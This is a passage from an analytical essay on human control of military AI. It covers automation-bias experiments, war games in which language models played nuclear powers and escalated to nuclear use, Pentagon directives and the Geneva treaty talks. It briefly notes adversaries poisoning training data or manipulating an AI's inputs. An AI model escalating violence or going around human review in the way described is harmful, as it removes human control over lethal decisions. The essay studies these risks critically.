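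The participants also knew which intelligence came from software, whereas, according to the NZ Herald, the reports to Israel's senior leaders did not show this. The experiment's results may therefore apply better to analysts who use the system than to commanders who receive the analysts' reports.

A second commenter on Schneier's post, citing the paper's tables, wrote that approval was higher among participants who felt vengeful towards the enemy, among men and among political conservatives. This is a reader's summary and may be inaccurate. If it is accurate, whether the same proposed target is approved depends partly on who is on duty. That would also give some support to the Israeli officer who said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a grieving soldier, though the mechanism's targets could still be wrong.

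One survey experiment uses a scenario modelled on Stanislav Petrov's decision about a missile warning. It is an undergraduate thesis, so it deserves less weight than the larger studies. Answers to such a scenario are also hard to score, because believing the alarm shows automation bias only if the scenario gives respondents enough information to justify doubting it. Respondents also face no real consequences for a wrong answer.

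### Civilians and a chatbot

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) found much more deference in three experiments at the Wharton School with 1,372 participants. The experiments used an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that each bring a wrong answer quickly to mind. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

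The researchers let participants consult an AI assistant and controlled whether its answers were correct. People accepted its correct answers 93% of the time and its incorrect answers 80% of the time, according to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’*. Those with access to AI also reported 11.7% higher confidence than those without it. Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender" when a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of both intuition and deliberate reasoning.

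The gap between the 80% in the Wharton experiments and the cadets' 8% does not show that civilians are ten times as likely to accept wrong advice, because the studies counted acceptance differently. Cadets had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, and Kahn and colleagues counted them as following it only if they changed that answer. A cadet who had already made the same mistake as the algorithm did not count. In the Wharton experiments, people could ask for help before settling on an answer, so someone who would have said "10 cents" anyway could count as accepting the chatbot's mistake.

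The change in accuracy gives a better idea of how much the chatbot influenced people. In *The AI Mind Trick*, a newsletter summary of the paper, Brian reports that accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the chatbot was right, and about 15 points lower when it was wrong. A fall of 15 points is serious, but much smaller than 80% acceptance might suggest. On these figures, access to the chatbot would improve average accuracy if the chatbot was right more than 37.5% of the time.

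The rise in confidence is more worrying for human control. An officer who feels sure about a target probably won't look at another image or ask a colleague, as an unsure officer might. Saying "I don't know" is often the most useful response a reviewer can give in targeting, but *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that even wrong advice makes people less willing to admit ignorance, including when they have a financial reason to be accurate.

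### Why the results differ

Part of the difference is probably due to whether people make their own judgment before they see the machine's. Someone who has already identified an aircraft has an opinion to compare with the machine's and may be reluctant to abandon it, while someone who asks a chatbot first may never form one. Most targeting software also gives its answer first, since its purpose is to find targets nobody has yet looked at. A command could ask reviewers to assess some of the raw intelligence before they see a recommendation, but the software would then save less time.

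Shereshevsky argues that people are often reluctant to rely on machines when a decision is dangerous, and the stronger aversion at high levels of collateral damage supports this. But the danger in the experiments was not real, and participants could easily be cautious because refusing a strike had no consequences for them. In war, high stakes can also push people towards approval. A reviewer may fear that refusing will let an attacker escape, and some of the officers who described Lavender had superiors shouting for more targets.

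Time pressure seems to increase reliance on AI, but the evidence is limited. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a study of AI in pathology, measured how closely people's estimates of tumour cells followed the software's advice, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). The average rose from 0.49 without time pressure to 0.55 with it, while people's confidence in their answers barely changed, from 3.65 to 3.63 out of 5. In the Wharton experiments, according to Brian's summary, people still followed wrong answers under time pressure and when they could earn money for accuracy.

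Horowitz and Kahn's participants changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds when an algorithm advised them. Those rounds gave participants less time but also hid more of the aircraft, so time pressure may explain little of the rise. A military study that varied only the time for each target would be more useful.

Training is the most hopeful explanation for the cadets' results, but the system's track record may matter just as much. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. In the aircraft experiments, the algorithm was right about half the time over at most ten rounds, so nobody could have learned to depend on it. Many chatbot users, by contrast, come to an experiment after months or years of getting mostly useful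 answers.

Deference may also depend on whether people see the machine fail. Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier work showing that distrust grows after a failure, even when the system is usually reliable. This might keep users careful in a job where mistakes soon become obvious, but mistakes in an air strike often go unnoticed, especially if nobody checks who was in the building. Soldiers who start out suspicious of an algorithm could lose that suspicion over a few hundred approvals without good evidence that it is reliable.

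### Do explanations correct trust or merely raise it?

*Black Box Warfare* found that "explainable AI" features reduced aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluations of the software's recommendations. According to the commenter who cited the second experiment's tables, the features in that experiment were three pieces of source data for each proposed strike. Showing a reviewer the evidence seems clearly better than showing only a conclusion.

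But less aversion is an improvement only if people approve more of the right recommendations without also approving more of the wrong ones. The invented figures below are for 1,000 recommendations, 100 of which are wrong.

| What the reviewer sees | Right ones approved | Wrong ones approved | Share of all recommendations approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 540 of 900 | 30 of 100 | 57% |
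| An explanation that reassures | 720 of 900 | 50 of 100 | 77% |
| An explanation that exposes errors | 720 of 900 | 10 of 100 | 73% |

Both explanations reduce aversion, but the reassuring one leads people to approve five times as many wrong targets as the one that exposes errors. A researcher who counted only approvals would still conclude that the reassuring explanation worked better. Researchers therefore need to know which recommendations are wrong and report approval rates for right and wrong recommendations separately. "More thoughtful" evaluation is encouraging, but a person can think hard about misleading evidence and still reach the wrong conclusion.

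Drawing on a review by Romeo and Conti, Kahn and colleagues write that the best designs encourage people to verify an output independently. Explanations that are simplistic or take a lot of effort to follow can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI.

An explanation is useful to a reviewer if it could show that the machine is wrong. If software reports that it chose a man because his phone belongs to a group of known militants, the reviewer learns why it chose him, but not whether he still has the phone. A note that nobody has confirmed the phone's user for six weeks would give the reviewer a reason to stop.

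An explanation can also leave out evidence against striking a target, as another reader of Schneier's post pointed out. Three facts that all favour a strike can make the case look stronger than it is. A reviewer would find it harder to mistake a selective case for a complete one if the software had to show the best evidence against the strike, or list where it had searched for such evidence.

### From individual deference to organisational reliance

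Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that an officer can distrust AI and still belong to an organisation that depends on it heavily. If an army's standard procedures direct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the results could be bad even if no operator shows automation bias, and the responsibility would lie with senior leaders. Kahn and colleagues suspect that this happened with Lavender, and that its use reflected the levels of confidence commanders had accepted rather than deference by individual officers.

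Surveys of individual attitudes cannot detect this kind of reliance. A headquarters decides how many recommendations each reviewer receives, what the reviewer can look up, and whether rejecting a recommendation requires a written justification. It may also tell staff that a system has passed extensive testing, and the West Point results suggest that such a statement influences people even when it is unrelated to the accuracy of the advice.

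Officers who are wary of AI can also end up approving far more targets simply because the system generates so many. Shereshevsky imagines a human process that identifies 100 legitimate targets a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If officers approved 80% of the human-generated targets but only 40% of the AI-generated ones, they would be showing a strong aversion to the algorithm, yet they would approve 7,300 of its targets a year instead of 80 from the human process. He presents the danger of this expansion as a theoretical argument and says researchers still need to find out whether armies without such software would be any less destructive.

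The experiments also didn't measure commanders' beliefs. They asked participants to judge aircraft, strikes or puzzles, but not to estimate how many of an AI's errors a subordinate would catch. A commander who overestimates that number is overconfident in human control. The findings about aversion could add to this overconfidence. A commander who reads that soldiers distrust AI may conclude that they will stop its mistakes, but soldiers who reject more recommendations don't necessarily reject the wrong ones.

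Short experiments also provide little evidence about habit. If a system is right 99% of the time, about 90% of people who see ten recommendations will never see it make a mistake. The rest will see a mistake while the system is still new to them, whereas a reviewer in a long campaign might see one after several thousand correct answers and weeks of poor sleep. Showing each participant 30 errors at that rate would take about 3,000 recommendations. At 30 seconds each, that is 25 hours, compared with the 12 minutes that a typical West Point cadet spent on the survey.

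### How to measure overconfidence in control

A better experiment would test a whole chain of command and ask people to predict how well its checks work. One version could use 20 trained reviewers, several commanders and a replica system with simulated targets.

1. Each reviewer assesses 1,500 recommendations over a week or two. The experimenters make 2% of them wrong, so that each reviewer meets 30 errors, most of them late in the exercise.
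2. Before seeing any results, each commander predicts what share of the errors the reviewers will stop. The reviewers make the same prediction about themselves, and a group of officials makes it after reading only the written procedure.
3. The commanders choose how many recommendations the reviewers must assess in an hour. They get credit for sound targets and lose more for mistaken strikes.
4. The experimenters count the wrong recommendations that the reviewers stopped, and the sound ones that they rejected by mistake.

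Overconfidence is the predicted catch rate minus the actual one. With 600 chances to catch an error, the experimenters could estimate a catch rate of 30% to within about four percentage points, though consistent differences in skill between reviewers would make the estimate somewhat less precise. They would also need to count mistaken rejections, because otherwise a team that rejected everything would appear to have perfect control.

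The experimenters could then vary the conditions that seem to have mattered in real cases. Some reviewers would have access to a source outside the targeting system, while others would see only the database behind the recommendations. For some teams, the replica would be labeled as extensively tested. Some commanders would receive an audit of an earlier exercise before making their predictions. If those commanders predicted more accurately than the others and slowed the work down, regular audits would be an inexpensive remedy.

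Reviewers who suspect a test will probably check more carefully than usual, so the exercise would tend to overstate how many errors they normally catch. The experimenters could reduce this effect by building the test into routine training and telling personnel only that some exercises contain deliberate errors. They could not reproduce the fear, grief or pressure of a war, so they should be cautious about assuming that reviewers would catch the same share of errors in wartime.

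At the end, the experimenters would tell each commander the true catch rate and let them set the pace again. A commander who expected the reviewers to catch 80% of errors, and who slows the work down after learning that they catch 30%, was probably overconfident. One who keeps the same pace has accepted the risk. The reviewers might also do better than expected, in which case some commanders would be giving up useful speed because they trusted them too little.

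## War games: how belief in control affects a crisis

A commander who overestimates how well his reviewers catch errors may approve bad targets. In a standoff between two armed states, a leader who is overconfident in human control may also take risks that provoke the other side. He may send autonomous drones closer to its ships, let junior officers decide when to use them, and leave less time for anyone to call them back. Real crises like this are rare and mostly secret, so researchers study them with war games, in which people or language models play national leaders in an invented crisis.

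### How confidence makes a bad risk look good

Suppose a leader is thinking of sending armed drones on patrol near a rival's coast. The patrol brings a benefit of 1, and a clash would bring a loss of 100. On 5% of patrols, the drones do something that will start a clash unless a person stops them.

| | What the leader believes | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous errors that people stop | 90% | 40% |
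| Chance of a clash on each patrol | 0.5% | 3% |
| Expected cost | 0.5 | 3 |
| Benefit minus expected cost | +0.5 | −2 |

The leader orders the patrol because he overestimates how many of the drones' errors the people watching them will stop. He judges everything else correctly, including the drones, the benefit of the patrol and the harm a clash would do. The patrol would be worth its risk only if the people watching stopped at least 80% of the errors, and they stop fewer.

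Overconfidence changes the leader's choice only when the benefit of the patrol lies between 0.5 and 3. If the benefit were 5, the patrol would be worth even a 3% risk, and if the benefit were 0.2, he would refuse even at a 0.5% risk.

The leader's later choices can also lower the share of errors that reviewers catch. If he gives the reviewers less time because he trusts them, and they then stop only 20% of the errors, the chance of a clash rises to 4%.

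An overconfident commander may learn slowly from experience. If each patrol has a 3% chance of causing a clash, there is a 74% chance that ten in a row will pass without one, and he may take this as proof that his controls work. Over 50 patrols, the chance of at least one clash is 78%. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) add that commanders may judge an operation's results using the same data systems that informed it. They argue that this fosters an "illusion of precision and control" and raises the risk of escalation.

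A leader may also take the risk knowingly. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that a human review step can be a disadvantage against an enemy whose machines act without one. If facing such an enemy raises the benefit of the patrol from 1 to 4, a leader who knows the true risk may still send the drones.

### How AI could calm a crisis

Faster and better information could also make a clash less likely. A leader who learns early that an approaching vessel is a fishing boat has no reason to fire on it, and one who can see that no attack is coming has less reason to strike first. Schneider writes in *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea* that AI could improve early warning, make attacks more discriminate, and reduce the influence of fear, anger and fatigue. Early detection could also give a president more time to think, as Horowitz points out.

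However, better information depends on reliable sources. According to RAND, an American research institute, many experts worry that an adversary could subvert even a very capable AI by hacking it, poisoning its training data or manipulating its inputs.

The optimistic and pessimistic arguments can both be right about the same system. Suppose a drone patrol has a 4% chance of ending in a clash without the new software, and a leader who knows this keeps his drones at home. The software lowers the risk to 3%, but he believes it has fallen to 0.5%, so he sends them. Each patrol is safer than it would have been, but the chance of a clash has risen from zero to 3%. If the risk had fallen to 0.5%, sending the drones would have been reasonable. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether control improves as fast as people's confidence in it.

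### RAND's game and the speed of machines

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, reports the results of a war game that included AI and autonomous systems. According to RAND, the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, and players put their systems on different autonomous settings to signal resolve. RAND also reports that crewed systems may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, but that replacing crewed systems may not look like a weaker commitment to an ally.

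Speed can cause escalation even if each leader has a working off switch. Suppose each side's drones respond to the other's last move within five seconds, and a leader needs two minutes to notice what is happening and order a stop. The drones will have made 24 moves by then. Each leader may have tested his own system thoroughly, but neither could have tested how it would interact with the enemy's. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding human signals, especially de-escalatory ones, so a pause meant as an offer of peace might not slow the exchange.

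The players' use of autonomy as a signal is more surprising, because they were giving up some control on purpose. A threat is more convincing if the person making it can't easily back down. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible for this reason. A leader who understands that he is giving up control takes the risk knowingly. But a leader who switches his drones to automatic to frighten the enemy, assuming he can still call them back, believes he is making the threat without taking that risk.

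RAND called its report exploratory and recommended games with more scenarios. A single game can show that machine speed could start an unwanted escalation, but not how often this would happen. The takeaways also describe what the players did, but not how confident they were that they could stop their systems, so the game supports the argument's claim about speed better than its claim about belief in control.

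A later tabletop exercise with experts suggests a way to lower the real risk. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, ran it with the Hoover Institution to study how drones and uncrewed vessels could avoid collisions with Chinese ones. According to Breaking Defense, the participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety protocols even if China refused them or broke its word. In the patrol example, such protocols would reduce how often drones do something dangerous, whatever the leader believes about his reviewers.

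### Games about hacking nuclear command

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran a much larger set of games, with 580 players in 115 teams. They recruited players at the Naval War College, Harvard, Sandia National Laboratories and elsewhere, including events in Norway, Argentina and Thailand. More than half were senior professionals, and 16% said they had nuclear expertise.

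Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear power. In the first crisis, a neighbour of equal strength had stirred up an uprising in a disputed region and claimed the territory. The teams chose from 16 actions and wrote a plan. They then did the same for a worse crisis, in which the neighbour had invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike. The two crises took about three hours, and no opponent responded to the plans.

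The researchers randomly gave some teams a cyber exploit that could stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons by hacking its nuclear command network. They told some teams that the neighbour had a similar exploit against them. They described both exploits on cards in almost the same words, saying that the hack would probably work but nobody knew for how long.

| What the team had | Nuclear alert in the first crisis | Nuclear use in the second crisis |
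|---|---|---|
| An exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| An exploit and a vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| A vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

In these games, vulnerability mostly made players cautious. Many scholars had expected it to make teams more dangerous, because a state that fears losing its weapons might use them first. In the first crisis, 60% of players whose team had a vulnerability and no exploit said the vulnerability led to nuclear restraint, and 48% said so in the second. One of them wrote of "doubts on [whether] our nuclear deterrence was real".

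The exploit had the opposite effect. In the second crisis, 82% of the teams that had only an exploit used it, as did 92% of the teams that had an exploit and were also vulnerable. In that crisis, 43 teams described plans to disable the neighbour's nuclear forces, and 39 of those teams relied on hacking. Nineteen of the 39 combined it with other kinds of attack, such as air strikes.

The difference in alerts could easily be chance. If the four groups were about the same size, 41% against 28% means about 12 teams against eight. The difference in nuclear use is harder to attribute to chance. The nine or ten teams that used nuclear weapons all had an exploit, which would happen less than once in 500 times if the exploit made no difference.

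It is less certain that these teams were overconfident, since they were told on their card that the exploit had a high probability of success. The teams without an exploit provide better evidence of overconfidence. In the second crisis, just over 30% of them still planned to attack the neighbour's nuclear command, although nobody had told them they were able to. Some vulnerable teams also planned to patch a weakness they had no way to find. Schneider writes that players "wished away the uncertainty", and that those with little nuclear expertise were more inclined to use the exploit and attack the enemy's arsenal.

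The games also concerned hacking, not AI, and confidence in disabling an enemy's weapons is different from confidence in stopping one's own. They support the general idea that leaders who trust a technology will act more aggressively, but they do not show that trusting their reviewers has the same effect.

The plans to delegate launch decisions are more directly relevant to control. To protect their ability to retaliate, many vulnerable teams authorized lower commanders to launch nuclear weapons or proposed to automate the launch. One team told its commanders to retaliate after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command network. Under that order, a hacker or a software fault mistaken for an attack might have started a nuclear war.

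This partly contradicts the argument that leaders delegate because they feel in control. These teams delegated because they feared losing control. They may have been overconfident that delegation would solve the problem without creating a worse one.

The plans are also some evidence against the view that leaders would never give nuclear decisions to AI. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that a democratic leader who proposed this would soon lose power, and that authoritarian leaders are even less willing to hand such decisions to anyone. Players in a three-hour game have no voters or rivals, so they may find it easier to propose automation than a real cabinet would, though a real cabinet might also worry less about voters if it thought its command network was about to fail.

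Schneider and colleagues suggest that states build command networks with fewer central hubs and more alternative routes, so that an attacker can't be sure of disabling them. These games suggest that a less confident attacker would be more careful. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* similarly argues that highly centralised networks, though efficient, can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation.

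### Does a more accurate weapon make leaders bolder?

Another game came closer to testing belief in control directly. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, recruited 214 national security experts and divided them into 48 teams. In the scenario, many small Chinese militia vessels faced an American aircraft carrier and its escorts near the Taiwan Strait, and each team advised the president on rules for a new AI weapon. The researchers varied what they told the teams about the weapon's accuracy and its crew's training.

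Neither what the teams were told about the weapon's accuracy nor what they were told about the crew's training had a significant effect on their choices. If belief in control makes leaders bolder, teams with an accurate weapon and a well-trained crew should have recommended looser rules. In the second half of the game, the president used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese militia. After that, the teams' choices depended on whether China wanted to escalate.

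This result counts against a strong version of the argument, but 48 teams are too few to rule out a weaker one. With about 24 teams on each side of a comparison, a difference of 25 percentage points could fail to reach statistical significance. The experts may also have had firm views about AI weapons that a line in a briefing could not change.

The researchers would have needed about 350 teams, or more than 1,500 people, to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 15 points. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) points out that language models are tempting substitutes because they can play hundreds of games in a few hours.

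### Language models as leaders and advisers

Simulations with language models show how the models behave. They don't measure people's confidence in their control of AI, so they can't test whether that confidence leads to risk-taking. They are relevant here because a leader might ask a model for advice and overestimate how good it is or how easily staff would notice if it were bad.

Concern about machine players in war games predates chatbots. Lamparth and colleagues report that early American efforts to replace people with computer models led to more "rational" play and also more nuclear use. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts, and their study shaped much of the later research.

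Lamparth and colleagues also had three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, simulate teams of experts in their Taiwan game. Of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the human teams did, while GPT-4 matched the human teams on ten and GPT-4o on nine. All three models were more inclined than people to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to use the AI weapon for automated targeting.

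The models were poor at imitating disagreement. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the results, and the simulated discussions showed what the researchers call a "farcical harmony". A leader who asked one of these models to simulate a debate among his advisers might have mistaken the result for a consensus, even though a single model had produced every side of the debate.

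Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, in 21 games in which they played the leaders of two nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an action, and then chose one, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to full nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. The program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to simulate an accident, and the opponent could not tell that it was accidental.

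| Model | Nuclear signals, such as alerts | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | Full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played a side 14 times, so one game changes a percentage by about seven points. GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war twice, both times because the accident rule escalated a slightly less extreme action it had chosen. In one of those games, it described its chosen strikes as "strictly limited to military targets". No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

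GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effects. But an official who had tested GPT-5.2 only on open-ended crises might well have concluded that its advice was restrained and then relied on it in a crisis with an ultimatum.

A model's explanation can also sound more careful than its forecast. In one game, Gemini's analysis included the possibility that GPT-5.2's empty threats were hiding a real strike, but Gemini still predicted de-escalation, and GPT-5.2 annihilated Gemini's side. A leader reading that analysis could have been reassured that the model had considered the danger.

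League and Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory got different results from Payne's. Their AI players led two nuclear-armed states with a long border dispute and avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players also wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a menu, so the researchers cannot say whether the explicit goal, the free choice of moves or something else explains the difference.

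League and Dawson report that Payne found tactical nuclear use in 95% of simulations. In Payne's overview, however, 95% is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, a much less alarming finding.

Researchers also disagree about why models escalate. According to League and Dawson, Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie blame the models' training texts, which contain a lot about coercion and deterrence and little about backing down. In War on the Rocks, Panda and Reddie note that commentators have drawn sweeping and opposite conclusions from Payne's study, which he had hedged more carefully than the headlines suggested. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that games where models fight each other in abstract scenarios offer limited insight into real escalation.

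The uncertainty is itself a reason for leaders to be cautious about a model's advice. If stating a goal is enough to turn a restrained model into an aggressive one, then an aide's phrasing could decide the answer. Asking the same question again would not reveal the problem. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a precise but wrong weight. An aide could instead ask the question in several ways, with and without a stated goal or a deadline, and treat the advice as unreliable if it changes.

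### How far a game predicts a crisis

The best evidence in these games comes from comparing teams whose randomly assigned cards differed in one respect. The raw percentages are much less informative. About 9% of the teams in the hacking games used nuclear weapons in the second crisis, but this is not a reliable estimate of how often real cabinets would.

Several features of a game could make players too bold. League and Dawson note that games give people a strong bias towards action, since doing nothing for three hours is boring. Nobody dies, and players never have to carry out their plans. In a real crisis, other people can object to a plan before the attack, as officials did before American forces boarded the Chinese ship. Other features could make players too cautious. Players are rested and have no dead comrades to avenge, and in the hacking games the enemy never hit back.

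The research method can also affect the result. *Evidence of the unthinkable* used both a war game and a survey to examine whether nuclear weapons tailored for limited use make escalation more likely. The survey suggested that they do, but the effect was smaller in the game. Schneider and colleagues found that 97.5% of players in an online version of their game answered questions about the scenario correctly, compared with 73% of people who took an identical survey. Players also had to persuade their colleagues, and one player who pushed for a nuclear attack as head of state reported being "overruled and impeached".

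War games are probably better than surveys at showing how a group reaches a decision through argument, but there is little evidence to check the predictions of either against, because no two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 show how trained officers responded to doubtful warnings, but not what a cabinet would do with a weapon it trusted.

The link between confidence in a technology and aggression is plausible and has some experimental support so far. There is much less evidence for the narrower claim that leaders take more risks because they think people will catch a machine's errors. The hopeful argument about earlier or more accurate warning is no better tested, because none of these games compared leaders who had such warning with leaders who didn't. The European Leadership Network's *Play to Prevent* recommends that governments fund more experimental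 games on how AI influences real people making hard decisions. In one such game, organizers could give every team the same drones and the same rival, but tell half the teams that human reviewers stop 90% of the drones' errors and the other half that they stop 40%. If the first group sent its drones closer to the rival's coast, that would be direct evidence that belief in control raises the risk.

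## Rules on human judgment and the assurance they give

The main American rule on human control of weapons is Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy from 2012 that the department rewrote in 2023. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This doesn't mean that a person must approve every attack, although it sounds that way. Michael Santoro, a professor of management, points out in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute that the directive doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop for every decision to use force.

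### What the directive covers

The directive requires developers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate judgment, but it does not fix where or how they exercise it. The judgment might be choosing which building a guided bomb hits, or deciding to switch a ship's defenses to automatic when it faces a salvo of missiles. Kahn describes the wording as deliberately broad because it has to fit many kinds of system, and she stresses that people stay responsible even when a weapon acts by itself.

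It is hard to show that an officer has broken a rule requiring "appropriate" human judgment. An inspector can check whether she approved a strike, but can't check whether her judgment was appropriate until someone has specified how much she needed to know and how long she needed to think.

The directive binds the armed services and the rest of the Pentagon but not foreign forces, and it affects companies only through what the Pentagon buys from them. Because it is department policy and not law, a defence secretary can change it without asking Congress.

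Rosen and Anderson-Samways write in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive does not cover decision-support systems. They argue that officials, presuming that such software only informs a person who then decides, have given it little scrutiny. The directive would therefore cover a missile that chose one target by itself but not a program that nominated 1,000 buildings for ordinary missiles. Yet the program could cause far more wrongful deaths if the people reviewing its list missed most of the mistakes.

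Even the line between weapons and other systems is disputed. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, writes that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and favours an update. There is no public sign that the Pentagon revised its directive on autonomous weapons in 2026. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, writing after the war with Iran began, were still asking for the directive to cover decision support.

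### New doctrine, new contracts and a hearing

In April, the Pentagon approved a new version of its doctrine on how American forces choose targets without announcing the change, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which says Bloomberg reviewed a copy. The doctrine describes current practice as human in the loop, with a person initiating actions. It envisages future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the person on the loop. It adds that the speed of war and the progress of America's adversaries may require completely autonomous systems.

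The doctrine also warns forces against relying too heavily on AI output without human control, according to Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of the same report. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI, but doesn't supply them.

When Bloomberg asked about this, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The reply and the doctrine can both be accurate, since the reply describes the present and the doctrine describes a possible future. But many listeners would take "always" as a promise about the future too. The reply also covers only "critical" decisions, and the Pentagon decides which ones those are.

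The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 called for faster adoption and for contracts that would let the department use a supplier's models for any lawful purpose. This led to a public dispute with Anthropic, whose model Claude the military was using. The company wanted to rule out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) see the dispute as a conflict between rules for civilian AI and a state's demand to run its own security policy.

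Anthropic and the government both had a reasonable case. A supplier knows its model's weaknesses and may not want to sell it for a task it does badly, while a government can object to a private company deciding which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. But a ban on fully autonomous weapons would not have covered what Claude was reportedly doing in Maven, where it helped to generate targets that people then approved. Even a complete win for Anthropic would not necessarily have revealed how many wrong targets those people caught.

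Oliverio reports that critics at a congressional hearing on 16 September warned that AI targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate. If they are right, an officer can have full authority over a strike but too little time to confirm what it will hit.

### Two more years of talks in Geneva

International rules have the same gap. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member countries. They agreed at a review conference in November 2026 to spend two years developing an international instrument, according to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

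The states at the conference did not agree that the instrument would be binding. In October, 163 states had backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations, the Red Cross recalled in News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But every decision needs consensus, and the United States and Russia are reluctant to accept binding limits. Some governments objected even to the word "negotiate", so the text says "elaborate".

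A group of government experts will now draft the instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", although the secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity. It wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

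Kahn notes that the experts' draft text refers to automation bias, so the delegates know that a person at a screen may not provide much control. But the talks are about autonomous weapons. Unless governments widen the scope of the talks, a treaty could fail to cover decision-support systems, much as the nuclear pledges left out most of the warning and analysis behind a launch decision.

A strict treaty could encourage nominal human control. Suppose it bans drones that pick their own targets but allows them if an officer approves each target. A manufacturer could comply by adding a prompt that gives the officer two seconds to decide. The drone would then be legal but perhaps hardly any safer. To prevent this, the treaty would have to specify what the officer must know and how much time she must have before approving a target.

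### How a safeguard can make a bad system acceptable

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in 2022 that people often can't do the checking that human oversight policies expect of them, and that these policies make it easier for agencies to adopt flawed systems.

A hypothetical case illustrates the second fault. Officials are considering targeting software that is wrong 10% of the time. They would reject it if nobody checked its output, but they accept it because analysts will review every target. The analysts turn out to catch only one error in ten, so 9% of all recommendations are errors that get through review. Without the promise of review, the officials would not have adopted the software, and these errors would not have happened.

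Green's argument depends on what the officials would have done without the requirement. If they would have adopted the software anyway, the requirement did some good, because the analysts prevented a tenth of the software's errors. Armed forces under pressure to keep up with a rival may well adopt such software with or without a requirement.

Davidovic also argues that if everyone treats human control as the answer, they neglect other answers, including not using AI for a particular task at all. She calls the illusion of meaningful oversight dangerous for this reason.

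After an accident, the nearest human operator can take the blame for a failure over which they had little real control. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation that chose it. An officer who approves a target in 20 seconds from a single screen could be blamed in this way.

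The military cases give her idea only mixed support. In the Vincennes case, the defence secretary ordered the air warfare adviser's letter of censure withdrawn. More than nine months after the Minab strike, the Pentagon had published no finding against anybody. The false report about the Chinese ship is a minor example that fits better, because one newspaper shifted the blame from the chatbot to the analyst when it retold the story. In war, cases where nobody is blamed may be at least as common as cases where the operator is.

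### Who gains from the assurance

Rules on human judgment give officials an answer to critics that reveals nothing secret. They can say "a human decides", which is easy to understand and usually true, without publishing an error rate or a review time.

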